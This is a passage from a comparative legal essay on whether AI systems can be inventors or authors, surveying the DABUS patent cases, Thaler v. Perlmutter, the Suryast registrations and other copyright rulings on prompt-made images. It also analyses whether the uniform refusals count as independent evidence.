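The company that built the agent might conceivably also have a claim. The German court left open whether manufacturing a system is enough. Under the withdrawn American guidance, general training would not have been enough, because the developer did not have ice or aircraft in mind. At least in Germany, employers who rely on an outside supplier's agent therefore have reason to settle by contract who owns any inventions.

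### Whether the rules reward silence about AI

Thaler complained to the English High Court that he was being penalized for transparency, because someone who named himself as the inventor and never mentioned an AI system would have met no objection. The judge said this was "no doubt correct" but that he should not be swayed by it. The intellectual property blog IPKat describes Thaler as a victim of his own honesty and treats it as certain that others are filing patent applications that name a person as the inventor of something an AI system created.

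The complaint applies well beyond his case. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) points out that most countries do not require applicants to disclose how they made an invention, and that offices generally accept the named inventors as correct. The system relies on people who were left out of an application to complain. An AI system cannot bring a claim, so this check is missing when a machine did the work.

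One reply is that Thaler failed because of what he said about DABUS, not because he mentioned it at all. He could have described it as a tool. The EPO has said since 2021 that applicants may explain a machine's role in the description, and the German court allowed him to do so on the form. But in Britain he also said that he did not meet the traditional criteria for an inventor, which an office can hardly ignore. A reader who commented on the IPKat post took the opposite view, arguing that if a machine cannot be the inventor, some person must be, so the office should have accepted Thaler's name and treated his remarks about DABUS as a mistake of law.

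The reply is stronger against Thaler than against the general criticism. The EPO's board refused even his statement that he caused the machine to act, and gave no example of wording it would have accepted. A cautious attorney who reads that decision will probably keep AI off the form, since mentioning it adds risk without any benefit.

Staying silent about an AI's role can also cause legal problems later. Shchetynin and colleagues warn that a competitor could have a patent invalidated by showing that the named person contributed nothing. In the United States, applicants and their lawyers must also disclose information that would make a claim unpatentable. The USPTO's 2024 guidance said that this could include evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's supposed contribution, and suggested that lawyers ask their clients whether and how they had used AI. That guidance has been withdrawn,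 but the duty still applies because it comes from a separate regulation. Thaler cited American penalties for false statements to explain his addendum at the EPO, but the examiners answered that his duties to another office had no bearing on a European application.

These deterrents depend on someone finding out what the machine did, and the evidence is usually in the applicant's own files. The English judge suggested considering whether applicants should have to identify AI-generated inventions. The USPTO's 2024 guidance imposed no general duty to report the use of AI, and the office expected that applicants would rarely need to submit any information about inventorship, so the judge was not quite right to believe that it already required such identification.

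## Machine authorship in copyright

Copyright offices and courts have ruled on machine-made works far less often than patent offices have ruled on DABUS, because copyright usually arises as soon as a work is made, without an application. A patent exists only once an office grants it, so Thaler had to apply in every place where he wanted one. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, forbids its members to make the protection of foreign works depend on registration. Some countries, including the UK, have no official copyright register.

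The question of who made a work therefore usually comes up only when someone sues over copying and the defendant disputes the claim. The record consists of a few registry decisions and some lawsuits about different pictures. ThePrint, an Indian news site, noted that Thaler has taken his copyright claim only to the United States and India, but his patent claims to 18 jurisdictions. The closest example of an identical copyright filing in several countries is "Suryast", a picture that an Indian applicant tried to register in three. Conclusions about copyright therefore rest on much less evidence than conclusions about patents.

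### Thaler v. Perlmutter

In May 2019, Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The office refused because no human had made it. Thaler asked twice for reconsideration. Each time, he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that the law did not require it.

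He lost in a federal trial court in 2023 and again on 18 March 2025 in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a unanimous ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, had no single word to rely on, as the judges in the American patent case had with "individual". She looked at how the rest of the Act treats authors:

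- An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property.
- Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, a right to end earlier transfers passes to the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
- A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature.
- Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or domicile.
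- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.
- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

None of these points is strong alone, as the judge admitted. An author need not have children or a domicile. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books by married women, although the law did not let them own the copyright. That example is a problem for the argument from legal capacity that several patent courts relied on, because it shows that a legal system can recognize an author who cannot hold the right. The D.C. Circuit could concede this point because capacity was only one of seven signs that Congress meant authors to be human.

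The court also relied on history. The Copyright Office had raised the question of computer authorship in 1966 and required a "human agent" in its 1973 rules. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 concluded that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. The judges inferred that "author" had a settled meaning when Congress used it in 1976. The commission's final report came out only in 1978, and its claim that a computer does only what someone directs it to do fits modern AI poorly. But the court's argument depends on what legislators understood in 1976, and nothing suggests they viewed computers differently.

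Thaler's best textual point was that companies can be authors. Under the rule on works made for hire, an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees create. Judge Millett relied heavily on the word "considered", reasoning that Congress would have written that employers "are" the author if it had thought they really were. On her reading, the rule immediately transfers a human employee's authorship to the employer.

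Thaler also tried to claim the copyright under the work-made-for-hire rule by treating the machine as his employee. The Copyright Office had answered that he had no contract with the machine. The court rejected his argument on the broader ground that the rule applies only to works of authorship, which need a human creator.

On policy, Thaler argued that refusing protection would discourage people from building and using creative machines. The judges replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives and that people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI. The second point depends on how much a person has to do to qualify, which the court expressly left open. It called disagreements about where to draw the line "neither here nor there" because Thaler had listed a machine as the sole author.

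The judges left two other questions undecided: whether the US Constitution itself requires a human author, and whether Thaler was the author because he had made and used the machine. He first made that second claim in the trial court, after telling the Copyright Office the opposite, and both courts held that he had given it up. Because of his own account of the facts, the judges did not examine what he had done, as in Australia, where he had agreed that he was not the inventor.

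The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force without endorsing it. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had urged the refusal, while outside groups on both sides had asked for a ruling. Thaler had asked the Court whether an AI system's output can have copyright without a "direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* page. That question was wider than the one the D.C. Circuit had decided, since people can contribute in ways that are neither direct nor traditional.

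### The same picture in India

Thaler applied to register the picture in India in 2022, this time naming DABUS as the author. After about four years without a decision, he went to the Delhi High Court, which ordered the Indian Copyright Office to decide within eight weeks. The office's decision, *Copyright Office Order* (2026), is dated 31 August.

Since 1994, Indian law, unlike American law, has named "the person who causes the work to be created" as the author of a computer-generated work. Thaler argued that DABUS was the immediate cause of the picture and that he was only an "upstream" cause. He also argued that an author need not be human, because a company can be the author of a film. The Registrar of Copyrights answered that a company is already a legal person before copyright law makes it an author. Thaler had conceded that DABUS is not a legal person.

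Unlike the American courts, the Registrar then asked what Thaler had done. Thaler had built and trained the system, chosen thesaurus entries and English sentences, supplied photographs he had taken, written short descriptions linking the pictures to the words, and started the process. The Registrar concluded that Thaler had caused this particular picture to be created and could be named as its author. He also found the picture original, because its composition was at least minimally creative and nothing showed that it copied an earlier work.

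At a hearing in June, the office offered to let Thaler put his own name on the form. He would agree only if the register also recognized DABUS as the generator. The Registrar rejected the application but left him free to pursue a claim that names the right author.

The United States and India therefore agreed about the machine but treated Thaler quite differently. Both copyright offices cited an 1884 US Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The US office cited it in refusing Thaler's application, and the Indian office cited it, through a later American decision, to support its finding that Thaler was the "effective cause" of the picture.

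Nanda and Subramanian (2026) argue in *Originality Without Authorship* that the Registrar confused starting a process with controlling its result. They point out that he described an author as someone with ultimate creative control, then accepted Thaler as the author largely because Thaler had initiated the process. The criticism is fair on the facts, because Thaler gave the system no text prompt and did not choose the composition. A defender could reply that the Indian statute requires a person to have caused the work and does not mention control. The order supports both sides, because the Registrar wrote in one paragraph that "creative control" was not an additional requirement, and in another that the author must have exercised "such creative control" that the work can fairly be traced to that person. He also confined the ruling to Thaler's application, so it is unclear how far it extends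 to other users of AI.

### "Suryast" in three countries

Ankit Sahni made "Suryast" with a program called the RAGHAV Artificial Intelligence Painting App. He gave it a photograph he had taken of a sunset, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the style to imitate, and a number that set how strongly to apply the style. He has called his attempts to register the image "legal test cases", according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic that is challenging one of them.

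India's copyright office registered the picture with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors and later issued a notice of withdrawal. It is unclear whether the entry is still on the register, but the 2026 order in Thaler's case would make it hard to defend, since the Registrar held that no AI system can be entered as an author. One of Thaler's representatives in that case was an "Ankit Sahani", who is probably the same man as Sahni. If so, the two campaigns are not independent.

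Canada registered the picture on 1 December 2021, again with both as co-authors. Its online application system issues certificates instantly, and the office says it does not verify what applicants write. Like South Africa's DABUS patent, the registration was accepted without any known reasoning. In its court brief, CIPPIC complains that people abroad now cite the registration as evidence that Canada recognizes AI authors.

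The US Copyright Office refused to register the same picture in December 2023 for lack of human authorship. On 8 May 2026 Sahni sued the office in California in *Suryast U.S. Enterprises v. Perlmutter*. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026), he says he is the author because he used his own photograph to prompt the tool. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) treats whether a machine can be an author as largely resolved in the United States, which leaves Sahni's own contribution as the open issue.

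CIPPIC asked Canada's Federal Court in July 2024 to remove or correct the registration. It argues that an author must be human and that Sahni's choice of three inputs was too trivial and mechanical to count as the "skill and judgment" Canadian law requires. Sahni defends the entry as an honest record of how he made the picture. He says he used skill and judgment in taking the photograph and that RAGHAV contributed its own interpretation. He also argues that Canadian law already recognizes non-human "makers" of films. India's Registrar rejected a similar argument.

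As far as is known, the court has not yet ruled. In June 2026 it allowed a trade association, Music Publishers Canada, to join the case, and the association filed its arguments on 15 July (Music Publishers Canada, 2026). It wants the court to hold that only a human can be an author, to judge the human's contribution case by case, and to keep Canada consistent with other countries. Requiring a human author is easy to reconcile with that consistency, but judging the contribution case by case is harder because other countries disagree about how much a human must contribute.

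Sahni's filings are a better comparison than Thaler's because the picture and the inputs were the same throughout. Their outcomes depended heavily on whether an official examined the application. No Canadian or American court has assessed his contribution, so it is still unclear whether judges in the two countries would assess it differently.

### How much human input is enough

#### The United States

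The US Copyright Office set out its position in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 comments. It holds that people own what they themselves express in a work, such as their own drawing that remains visible in the output, their edits, or their arrangement of AI-made pieces. Prompts alone do not make the user an author, because with current tools they convey ideas and the system determines how those ideas are expressed. Revising a prompt many times does not change this, because the office considers it more like rolling dice again than reworking a canvas.

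*Allen v. Perlmutter*, before a federal court in Colorado, is the main test of that position. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. By his count, he entered at least 624 prompts and revisions. He then edited the chosen image in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software, and applied to register copyright in the whole work.

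The U.S. Copyright Office offered to register Allen's edits if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, and he declined. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the office argues that writing prompts and picking a favorite result do not make someone an author, however much effort they take. It also says it has registered thousands of works made with AI, so Allen's problem was "of his own making".

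Allen has a reasonable argument from the *Thaler* ruling, where the judges wrote that an author could be a person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". But Allen did not know what any given prompt would produce, and a client who sends a painter 624 instructions does not become the author of the painting. The comparison is imperfect because a human painter would own the copyright and the client could buy it, while the Copyright Office says that nobody owns the copyright in Allen's image.

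Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* page, and the office replied with its own request in January 2026. No decision has been reported. A ruling might not settle the matter, because the office asks the court to defer to its findings, and a judge who does so could hold only that the office had enough evidence for its findings about Midjourney.

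#### China

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognized a user's copyright in an AI-generated image, a kind of claim the US Copyright Office rejects. In *Li v. Liu*, Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. Liu, a blogger, removed Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court awarded Li 500 yuan (about $70) and an apology.

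The judges agreed that an AI model cannot be an author, because Chinese law gives that status only to people and organizations. They also held that the model's designers had not made this picture. Li had chosen and ordered about 150 prompts, many of them listing what to leave out. He had set technical parameters, looked at a first result, and changed the prompts and settings until he was satisfied. The court thought these choices reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It compared the model to a camera, which also saves its user from having to draw.

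Li could show how the picture had changed as he worked, and later claimants in China lost because they could not. A designer in Jiangsu province sued over children's chairs that resembled images she had made with Midjourney. A court in Zhangjiagang found that her prompts were too simple and that she could neither reproduce the images nor show how she had refined them. An appeal court in Suzhou agreed. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself publicized a ruling against a man who claimed copyright in an image of a cat pendant. He had no record of how he made the image and offered only a later reconstruction.

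These refusals narrow *Li v. Liu* without contradicting it. Chinese courts still accept that prompting can be authorship, but they expect evidence of individual choices. A user who writes one prompt and keeps no records has little chance of getting copyright protection, so in ordinary cases China comes closer to the American result.

#### A Czech ruling

In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague decided what was probably the first European case on machine authorship. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a contract in a formal setting, showing only their hands. A law firm copied the picture from his website. He lost because his only evidence that he had made the picture was his own statement, and because Czech law protects only the creative work of a natural person. The court said a prompt might amount to a theme or an idea, which copyright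 does not cover.

This ruling is close to the American view, but it is a limited precedent because a claim based on a single short prompt would be weak anywhere, including in China, and the ruling binds no other country. Courts throughout the European Union ask whether a work is the author's own intellectual creation, made through free and creative choices. A claim supported by detailed records of such choices would be much harder to decide.

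#### The United Kingdom

British law protects computer-generated works, which it defines as works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Copyright lasts 50 years from the year of creation, rather than the usual life of the author plus 70 years. India's rule on computer-generated works has a similar purpose.

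In 1988, Parliament gave copyright protection to machine-made output and named a human to own it, as Thaler wanted judges to do for patents, but it did not make the machine the author.

Judges have rarely had to decide who makes the "arrangements". The leading case, from 2006, concerned the frames that a computer displays during a video game of pool. The future Lord Kitchin, who later wrote the Supreme Court's DABUS judgment, held that the programmer was the author of the frames and the player was not. Someone who writes prompts for a picture does far more to shape it than a player does to shape the frames, but the developer of the image generator could still argue that it made the necessary arrangements.

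Copyright in an artistic work also requires originality. British courts now use the test they inherited from EU law, which requires an author's free and creative choices, and a work without a human author cannot easily meet it. Section 9(3) may therefore protect less than it seems to.

The government decided in 2022 to leave the section unchanged. In December 2024 it proposed abolishing the protection unless people could show that it was useful, and it appears to have kept to that plan in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI. No repeal is known to have followed. Even after a repeal, works that a person makes with the help of AI would remain protected under the ordinary rules.

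### An image made only with prompts

Suppose a designer uses an image generator to make a picture of a lighthouse in a storm. She writes 300 prompts, changing the light, the angle and the shape of the waves after seeing each result. She publishes one picture unedited, and a hotel copies it for a brochure. Her copyright position in each country would probably be as follows.

| Country | Would she own the copyright? | Main uncertainty |
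|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Whether the courts in *Allen* or *Suryast* reject the copyright office's view |
| China | Yes, if she kept good records | How much her prompts determined the picture |
| Czech Republic | Probably not | Whether detailed prompts are more than ideas |
| United Kingdom | Probably | Whether the work is original, and whether she or the developer made the arrangements |
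| India | Probably | Whether the ruling on Thaler extends to people who only write prompts |
| Canada | Unclear, though she could register | The Federal Court's ruling on "Suryast" |

In the United States, she would be worse off than Allen because she made no edits that the Copyright Office could register separately. If she is American, she also has to apply to the office before she can sue. In China, her case resembles Li's, and her weekend of revisions would help her if she had saved the prompts and the intermediate pictures.

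In Britain, she would first argue that she is the picture's author under the ordinary rules. If that failed, she could rely on section 9(3), which gives a shorter term of protection. The hotel would then have to argue that the work was not original or that someone else owned it.

The outcome in India is harder to predict than the table suggests. The user who wrote hundreds of prompts for one picture did more than Thaler to direct the final image, but Thaler had built the system and supplied his own photographs, and she did neither. The Registrar's test requires a close connection between the person and the particular work. Her prompts should establish that connection, although the Indian Copyright Office declined to rule on other kinds of AI-assisted creation.

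The hotel's lawyers would adapt their argument to the local law. In Beijing they would challenge her records, and in Prague they would argue that her prompts were only ideas, which copyright does not protect. In London they might ask whether she or the company behind the image generator made the arrangements necessary to create the image. She could therefore own the copyright in one country while anyone could use the image for free in another.

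### Comparison with the patent cases

Copyright repeats the patent pattern, but with less evidence and more disagreement about human authorship. No court or office is known to have considered whether a machine can be an author, ruled that it can, and kept to that ruling. India registered "Suryast" but later issued a notice of withdrawal, and Canada registered it without ruling on the question. Like many patent courts, the D.C. Circuit and India's Registrar treated a machine's inability to hold or transfer rights as evidence against recognizing it.

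Countries' disagreement about the human role matters more in copyright than in patents. Differences between their tests for a human inventor can stay hidden until someone challenges a patent, but the American position on prompts leaves the designer's picture without a copyright owner. British law, at least as written, protects a picture even when it has no human author. The two countries therefore differ on whether a right exists, as well as on who holds it.

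Differences in evidence may explain part of the split. The Chinese claimant who won had better records than the Czech claimant who lost, and India's Registrar heard about Thaler's photographs while the American judges refused to consider his contribution. But better records would not remove the difference between the U.S. Copyright Office, which says that effort in prompting does not matter, and the Beijing court, which relied on that kind of work.

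Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the American requirement of a human author will have little practical effect, because it does not stop people from protecting works they make with AI. The prediction is plausible for works with substantial human editing, and for the many works that nobody registers or disputes. It is less convincing for someone who only writes prompts, since a defendant she sues can ask in court how she made the work.

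Britain may narrow one of the gaps by repealing section 9(3). It would then join the countries that protect only what a human authored, and its courts would have to decide whether the designer's prompts made her the author. They have so far been able to avoid that question because of section 9(3).

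## Whether the cases work as an experiment

Any claim that Thaler ran an experiment rests on his patent applications, because too few people have made the same copyright request in several countries to show how legal systems respond to one question. Between 2018 and 2022 he claimed in 18 patent systems that a machine had made two inventions and should be named as their inventor. Comparative lawyers can rarely observe how so many systems treat the same claim. More often they take a set of facts and work out for themselves how each country would treat it.

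Michaels points out in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* that comparing results on the same facts can reveal similarities between legal systems, but can't show whether those similarities are accidental or necessary. The sixteen refusals in the DABUS cases could reflect a principle common to all patent laws. They could also come from tribunals reading one another's decisions, or from a claim so unusual that any system would have turned it down.

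### What a natural experiment needs

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control exposes one group to a "treatment" but not another. *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* (Sekhon and Titiunik, 2012) explains that researchers must assume the treatment was assigned as if at random. If it was, the groups differ only in the treatment, and the difference between their results measures its effect.

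The DABUS cases are not a natural experiment in the strict sense. All 18 systems received the request, so there is no untreated group, and the laws that varied between them were not assigned at random. The United States defines an inventor as "the individual" and Germany does not, but the two countries also differ in their courts, their legal history and the papers Thaler filed. Comparing them therefore cannot isolate the effect of that word. The cases are a natural experiment only in the looser sense that different systems received similar requests, and even then the requests came from a deliberate campaign.

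Sekhon and Titiunik also warn that true randomness does not make every comparison fair. Suppose officials redraw an electoral map and move randomly chosen voters from district A to district B. A researcher who wants to know how many votes a politician gains from being familiar might compare B's new voters with its old ones. But officials chose only among A's voters, so B's old voters may differ from the new ones in ways other than familiarity with the politician. The random choice does make the voters who moved comparable with those who stayed in A, but the two groups now face different candidates.

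This is a reason to compare DABUS decisions that differ in few respects. The best pair comes from Australia, where Justice Beach and the Full Federal Court had the same statute, form and agreed facts but reached opposite results. The comparison is imperfect because the appeal judges could also criticize Justice Beach's reasoning, but it still suggests that the wording of a statute can leave judges more freedom than sixteen refusals imply. Britain and New Zealand are another useful pair, since they define an inventor identically but differ in the surrounding provisions, and both refused.

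In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, the political scientist Thad Dunning proposes judging studies of this kind by how plausible the as-if-random assumption is, how credible the statistical model is, and how relevant the intervention is. The DABUS cases clearly fail on randomness. The "model" here is usually just a count of refusals, which is credible only if the refusals are independent. Relevance depends on whether Thaler's claim resembles claims other people are likely to make.

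### How constant the request was

Thaler's main request hardly changed from place to place. According to the Federal Court of Justice's *X ZB 5/22* (2024), his German form named DABUS and stated that artificial intelligence had created the invention independently. In Japan he described DABUS as "the artificial intelligence that autonomously made the present invention", according to the law firm Brooks Kushman's *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026). No tribunal is known to have decided the main request on these differences in wording. On whether a machine can be an inventor, the tribunals therefore considered about as uniform a request as litigation allows.

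Thaler is known to have filed fallback requests only in Germany, Switzerland, Britain and at the EPO, and he rewrote them as results came in. He first named himself as inventor in Britain and at the EPO two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court. He reworded the EPO addendum four months after the German ruling, and tried his name without an addendum there only after the Swiss court had accepted it in that form.

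This was sensible litigation, but it would ruin an experiment, because the case put to later tribunals depended on how earlier ones had ruled. The record is therefore much better evidence about whether a machine can be an inventor than about which human can be named instead. Unfortunately, the second question is the one the tribunals disagreed on.

### Who chose the countries and the facts

Thaler and Abbott picked the countries, and they were campaigning for a cause. In *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* (2024), Blaszczyk, a critic of that cause, quotes Thaler describing his legal activism as "a philosophical battle" to convince people that his systems are models of creativity and consciousness. Campaigners have reason to file where a win would attract attention. The 18 jurisdictions include the world's largest patent offices, but only one country in Africa and one in Latin America.

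The cases leave out some of the most informative countries. Austria, Cyprus and Monaco have looser rules on naming inventors, so they are the European countries where the rule that inventors must be human is most likely to be weak. Thaler is not known to have filed with their national offices. Israel is a partial substitute because applicants there need not name an inventor, and it still refused DABUS.

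Selection continued after the first decisions, because the loser decides whether to appeal. Thaler challenged refusals in most of the countries that issued them, so many refusals had to withstand a second review. Australia's was the only acceptance to be appealed, and it was overturned. The refusals are therefore better tested than South Africa's patent, the one acceptance that still stands, which nobody is known to have challenged.

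The campaign also chose the facts of the cases. Thaler said that DABUS had worked without human help, and most tribunals assumed this without testing it. Applicants who use AI can more easily name themselves as inventors. The courts therefore refused machine inventorship in a situation that some of them thought barely possible. The Federal Court of Justice and the EPO's Technical Board of Appeal doubted that AI makes inventions without any human input.

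Judges risk little by rejecting an extreme claim if they believe that the applicant could always name a suitable human instead. Their refusals are therefore weaker evidence of how they would rule if an applicant proved that no human qualified.

### Which decisions cited earlier ones

Thaler's cases ran for years, so later tribunals could read earlier decisions, and several did. The table covers only references to other DABUS decisions.

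| Date | Tribunal | Earlier decisions | What the tribunal did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2021 | Federal Court of Australia (Justice Beach) | Foreign decisions | Declined to consider them |
| 11 June 2024 | German Federal Court of Justice | EPO 2021; Court of Appeal 2021 and Supreme Court 2023 (UK); Australia 2022; United States 2022; New Zealand 2023 | Cited them as agreeing with its reading of German law |
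| 1 September 2025 | High Court of England and Wales | Germany 2024; Switzerland 2025 | Found them interesting but noted that the legislation differed |
| 5 February 2026 | EPO Technical Board of Appeal | EPO 2021; eleven decisions from seven countries, 2020 to 2025 | Followed the EPO ruling and listed the others in support |
| 15 April 2026 | Indian Patent Office | UK 2023; EPO; Australia 2022; also United States, Germany and Japan | Used the first three in its argument and all six as evidence of uniformity |

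A court can cite foreign rulings without being influenced by them. The German judges discussed foreign rulings in only two paragraphs, after explaining that German law had given the right to the inventor since 1936 and that most German scholars thought only a natural person could be an inventor. Four of the articles they cited for that view date from 2017 or 2018, before any office had ruled on DABUS. They also cited a few scholars who would let machines count as inventors. The German position therefore came from German law and scholarship, and the foreign cases seem to have confirmed it.

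The EPO's Technical Board relied on the EPO's own 2021 ruling, then listed eleven national decisions in a single parenthesis. The decisions came from seven countries: Germany, the UK, New Zealand, the United States, South Korea, Australia and Switzerland. Three were from Germany and three from England or the UK Supreme Court, so counting citations would overstate the agreement between countries.

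The Indian Patent Office, by contrast, relied on foreign decisions, though it also analyzed the Indian statute at length. It wrote that the British reasoning "applies squarely" to the Indian provision on who may apply for a patent. It used the EPO's ruling to interpret the duty to declare an inventor, and the Australian ruling to reject Thaler's claim to own whatever his machine produced.

Borrowing between jurisdictions made the decisions' reasoning look more alike than it was. The Indian official credited the UK Supreme Court with a requirement that inventors be people "capable of owning and transferring rights", but Lord Kitchin's judgment had relied mainly on the words and structure of the British Act. The argument from legal capacity was more prominent at the EPO and in Germany.

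The foreign material in the order can be traced to Kalyan Kankanala, who formally opposed the application before any grant. BananaIP's *AI Inventorship and the DABUS Refusal in India* reports that he gave the office a table of 30 entries covering 18 jurisdictions and argued that authorities in Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan, Australia and the EPO had uniformly refused DABUS. The order lists the same six and also calls them uniform. BananaIP's account is sympathetic to Kankanala, but the overlap is easy to see. The office rejected his opposition in a separate order, without attributing any argument to him by name. The order does not mention South Africa's patent. Thaler had also cited foreign precedents, so the official was choosing between two advocates' selections.

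### Galton's problem

Social scientists call this difficulty Galton's problem. Gilardi (2012) recounts in *Interdependence* that when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared the customs of many societies in the 1880s, Francis Galton asked how independent those customs were. Some tribes might have taken a custom from a common source, which would make their customs "duplicates of the same original". Gilardi also quotes the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune, who later wrote that if similarity within a group results from diffusion, there is only one independent observation.

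By a standard formula, if *n* results all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average carries about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. Sixteen refusals would count as sixteen independent refusals if *r* were 0, four if it were 0.2, and one if it were 1. Nobody has measured *r* for the DABUS decisions, and it would differ between pairs of countries, since the legal systems of Britain and New Zealand are closer than those of Japan and Brazil. But even modest dependence would make the count of sixteen overstate the evidence.

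Citations are only one reason the decisions aren't independent. The British, Australian, New Zealand and Indian statutes all derive from earlier English law, and Germany, Switzerland and Britain all belong to the European Patent Convention. Thaler's team also made similar arguments everywhere, including the comparison with a farmer's calves. Two courts that never read each other's decisions could therefore reach the same answer because they had inherited similar laws and heard the same case argued in a similar way.

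### How legal systems come to agree

Much of the political science research on why countries adopt similar policies applies here, although in these cases courts were interpreting existing laws, not governments choosing new ones. In their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of liberal policies, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) say that diffusion occurs when a country's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". They start from the assumption that countries decide independently, which a researcher has to disprove. They distinguish four routes of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

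Coercion and competition explain little about the DABUS cases. To show coercion, a researcher would have to identify a powerful actor that wanted the policy and the means it used to press others to comply. No such actor is known, and the treaties leave the definition of an inventor open. Competition would mean countries changed their rules to attract business from rivals. South Africa's patent might have started such competition, but no other country is known to have followed. Learning would require evidence about how well a policy worked, and one unlitigated patent provides almost none.

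Emulation is more plausible. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) describes it as copying a widely used model out of a desire to conform. It becomes more likely as more countries adopt the model, and it takes less work than a full analysis. The paper also notes that governments facing the same problem can adopt similar policies without knowing what the others have done, just as people open their umbrellas at the same moment because it is raining.

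Holzinger and Knill define convergence as policies becoming more similar over time, so that the spread between countries shrinks. By this definition, describing the DABUS refusals as convergence is questionable, because most patent systems seem to have assumed a human inventor before Thaler filed anything. If so, the refusals show that the systems already agreed and kept agreeing when tested. Their outcomes converged in the sense that they reached the same result, but few of them had to change position to reach it.

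### Four explanations of the refusals

Shared statutory structure, a shared idea of legal personality and low stakes could each have led courts to the same result independently. The alternative explanation is that courts imitated one another.

Under these laws, the right to a patent starts with the inventor, and everyone else acquires it from the inventor. If that structure explains the refusals, the exact word for "inventor" should matter little. The refusals under differently worded laws, especially New Zealand's, support this. The same explanation implies a different result where the right starts with someone else, but none of the best-documented cases tests that. German law gave the right to the applicant, but only until 1936.

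Copyright provides a partial test of whether statutory structure explains the refusals. India's statute names the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created as its author. The Registrar was willing to accept Thaler as author on that basis, but still refused the machine. The different structure improved the human's position without helping the machine, so structure is probably not the whole explanation.

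The idea of legal personality also predicts the refusals, since a machine cannot hold rights anywhere. The Indian order relies on it most, citing the General Clauses Act of 1897 and the criminal code of 2023, which both extend "person" to companies and associations but do not mention machines. But if personality were decisive, a judge who accepted that machines lack it should have refused DABUS, and companies should have qualified as inventors. Justice Beach agreed that a machine cannot own or assign anything, yet accepted it as an inventor. The United States, Canada and Australia exclude companies as inventors even though companies can own and assign property. Many courts found the lack of personality a sufficient reason to refuse, but not everyone who accepted that machines lack it reached that result.

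Timing is the best check on imitation. In *Prerequisites Versus Diffusion*, Collier and Messick used the timing of social security adoption to weigh conditions within countries against influence between them. If the DABUS refusals had spread by imitation, the early decisions should be mixed and the later ones uniform. But the EPO and the British office refused within weeks of each other in late 2019, when there were almost no earlier decisions to copy, and the English High Court agreed in September 2020. The South African and Australian acceptances came only in July 2021. No court is known to have accepted a machine inventor since the Australian reversal in April 2022, which fits imitation but also fits the other explanations.

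Imitation therefore cannot explain how the agreement began. It may explain why later officials felt confident, most clearly in India. But reading other courts' rulings does not always lead to agreement. Braun and Gilardi (2006) concluded from a model of policy diffusion that convergence is only one possible outcome. The EPO's board discussed the German ruling at length and endorsed its principle that a human can be the inventor when AI was used, but rejected the sentence that Germany had accepted.

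Low stakes could also have made refusal easy. If so, judges who saw little harm in refusing should have left any change to the legislature, while a judge who saw serious harm should have been tempted to accept the machine as an inventor. The German court fits this explanation because it reasoned that applicants who use AI normally have a reasonable way to file. Justice Beach also fits, because he feared that some inventions would otherwise go unprotected. Lord Justice Birss's dissent fits less well. He rejected the machine as inventor but would have let the applications proceed without a named inventor, which would have avoided the harm without recognizing a new kind of inventor.

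Other judges' decisions count against this explanation. The Full Court in Australia thought the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency" but still refused. The American judges found their statute so clear that the stakes made no difference.

The EPO's 2026 decision shows what judges may do when they notice that more is at stake. The board observed that if no natural person could count as the inventor of an AI-generated invention, nobody could patent it, even though the Convention does not exclude such inventions. It therefore accepted that, in principle, a human who made a causal contribution can be the inventor. As long as judges can broaden which humans count as inventors, they have little reason to accept machines as inventors. A real test would need a valuable invention for which no human could plausibly be named as the inventor.

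Statutory structure accounts for more of the record than the other three explanations because it fits the early refusals, the differences in wording and the result in New Zealand. Low stakes probably explain why so few judges looked for a way around it. Sixteen related decisions cannot show how much each cause contributed, particularly when shared structure often results from earlier borrowing between countries.

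### The presumption of similar results

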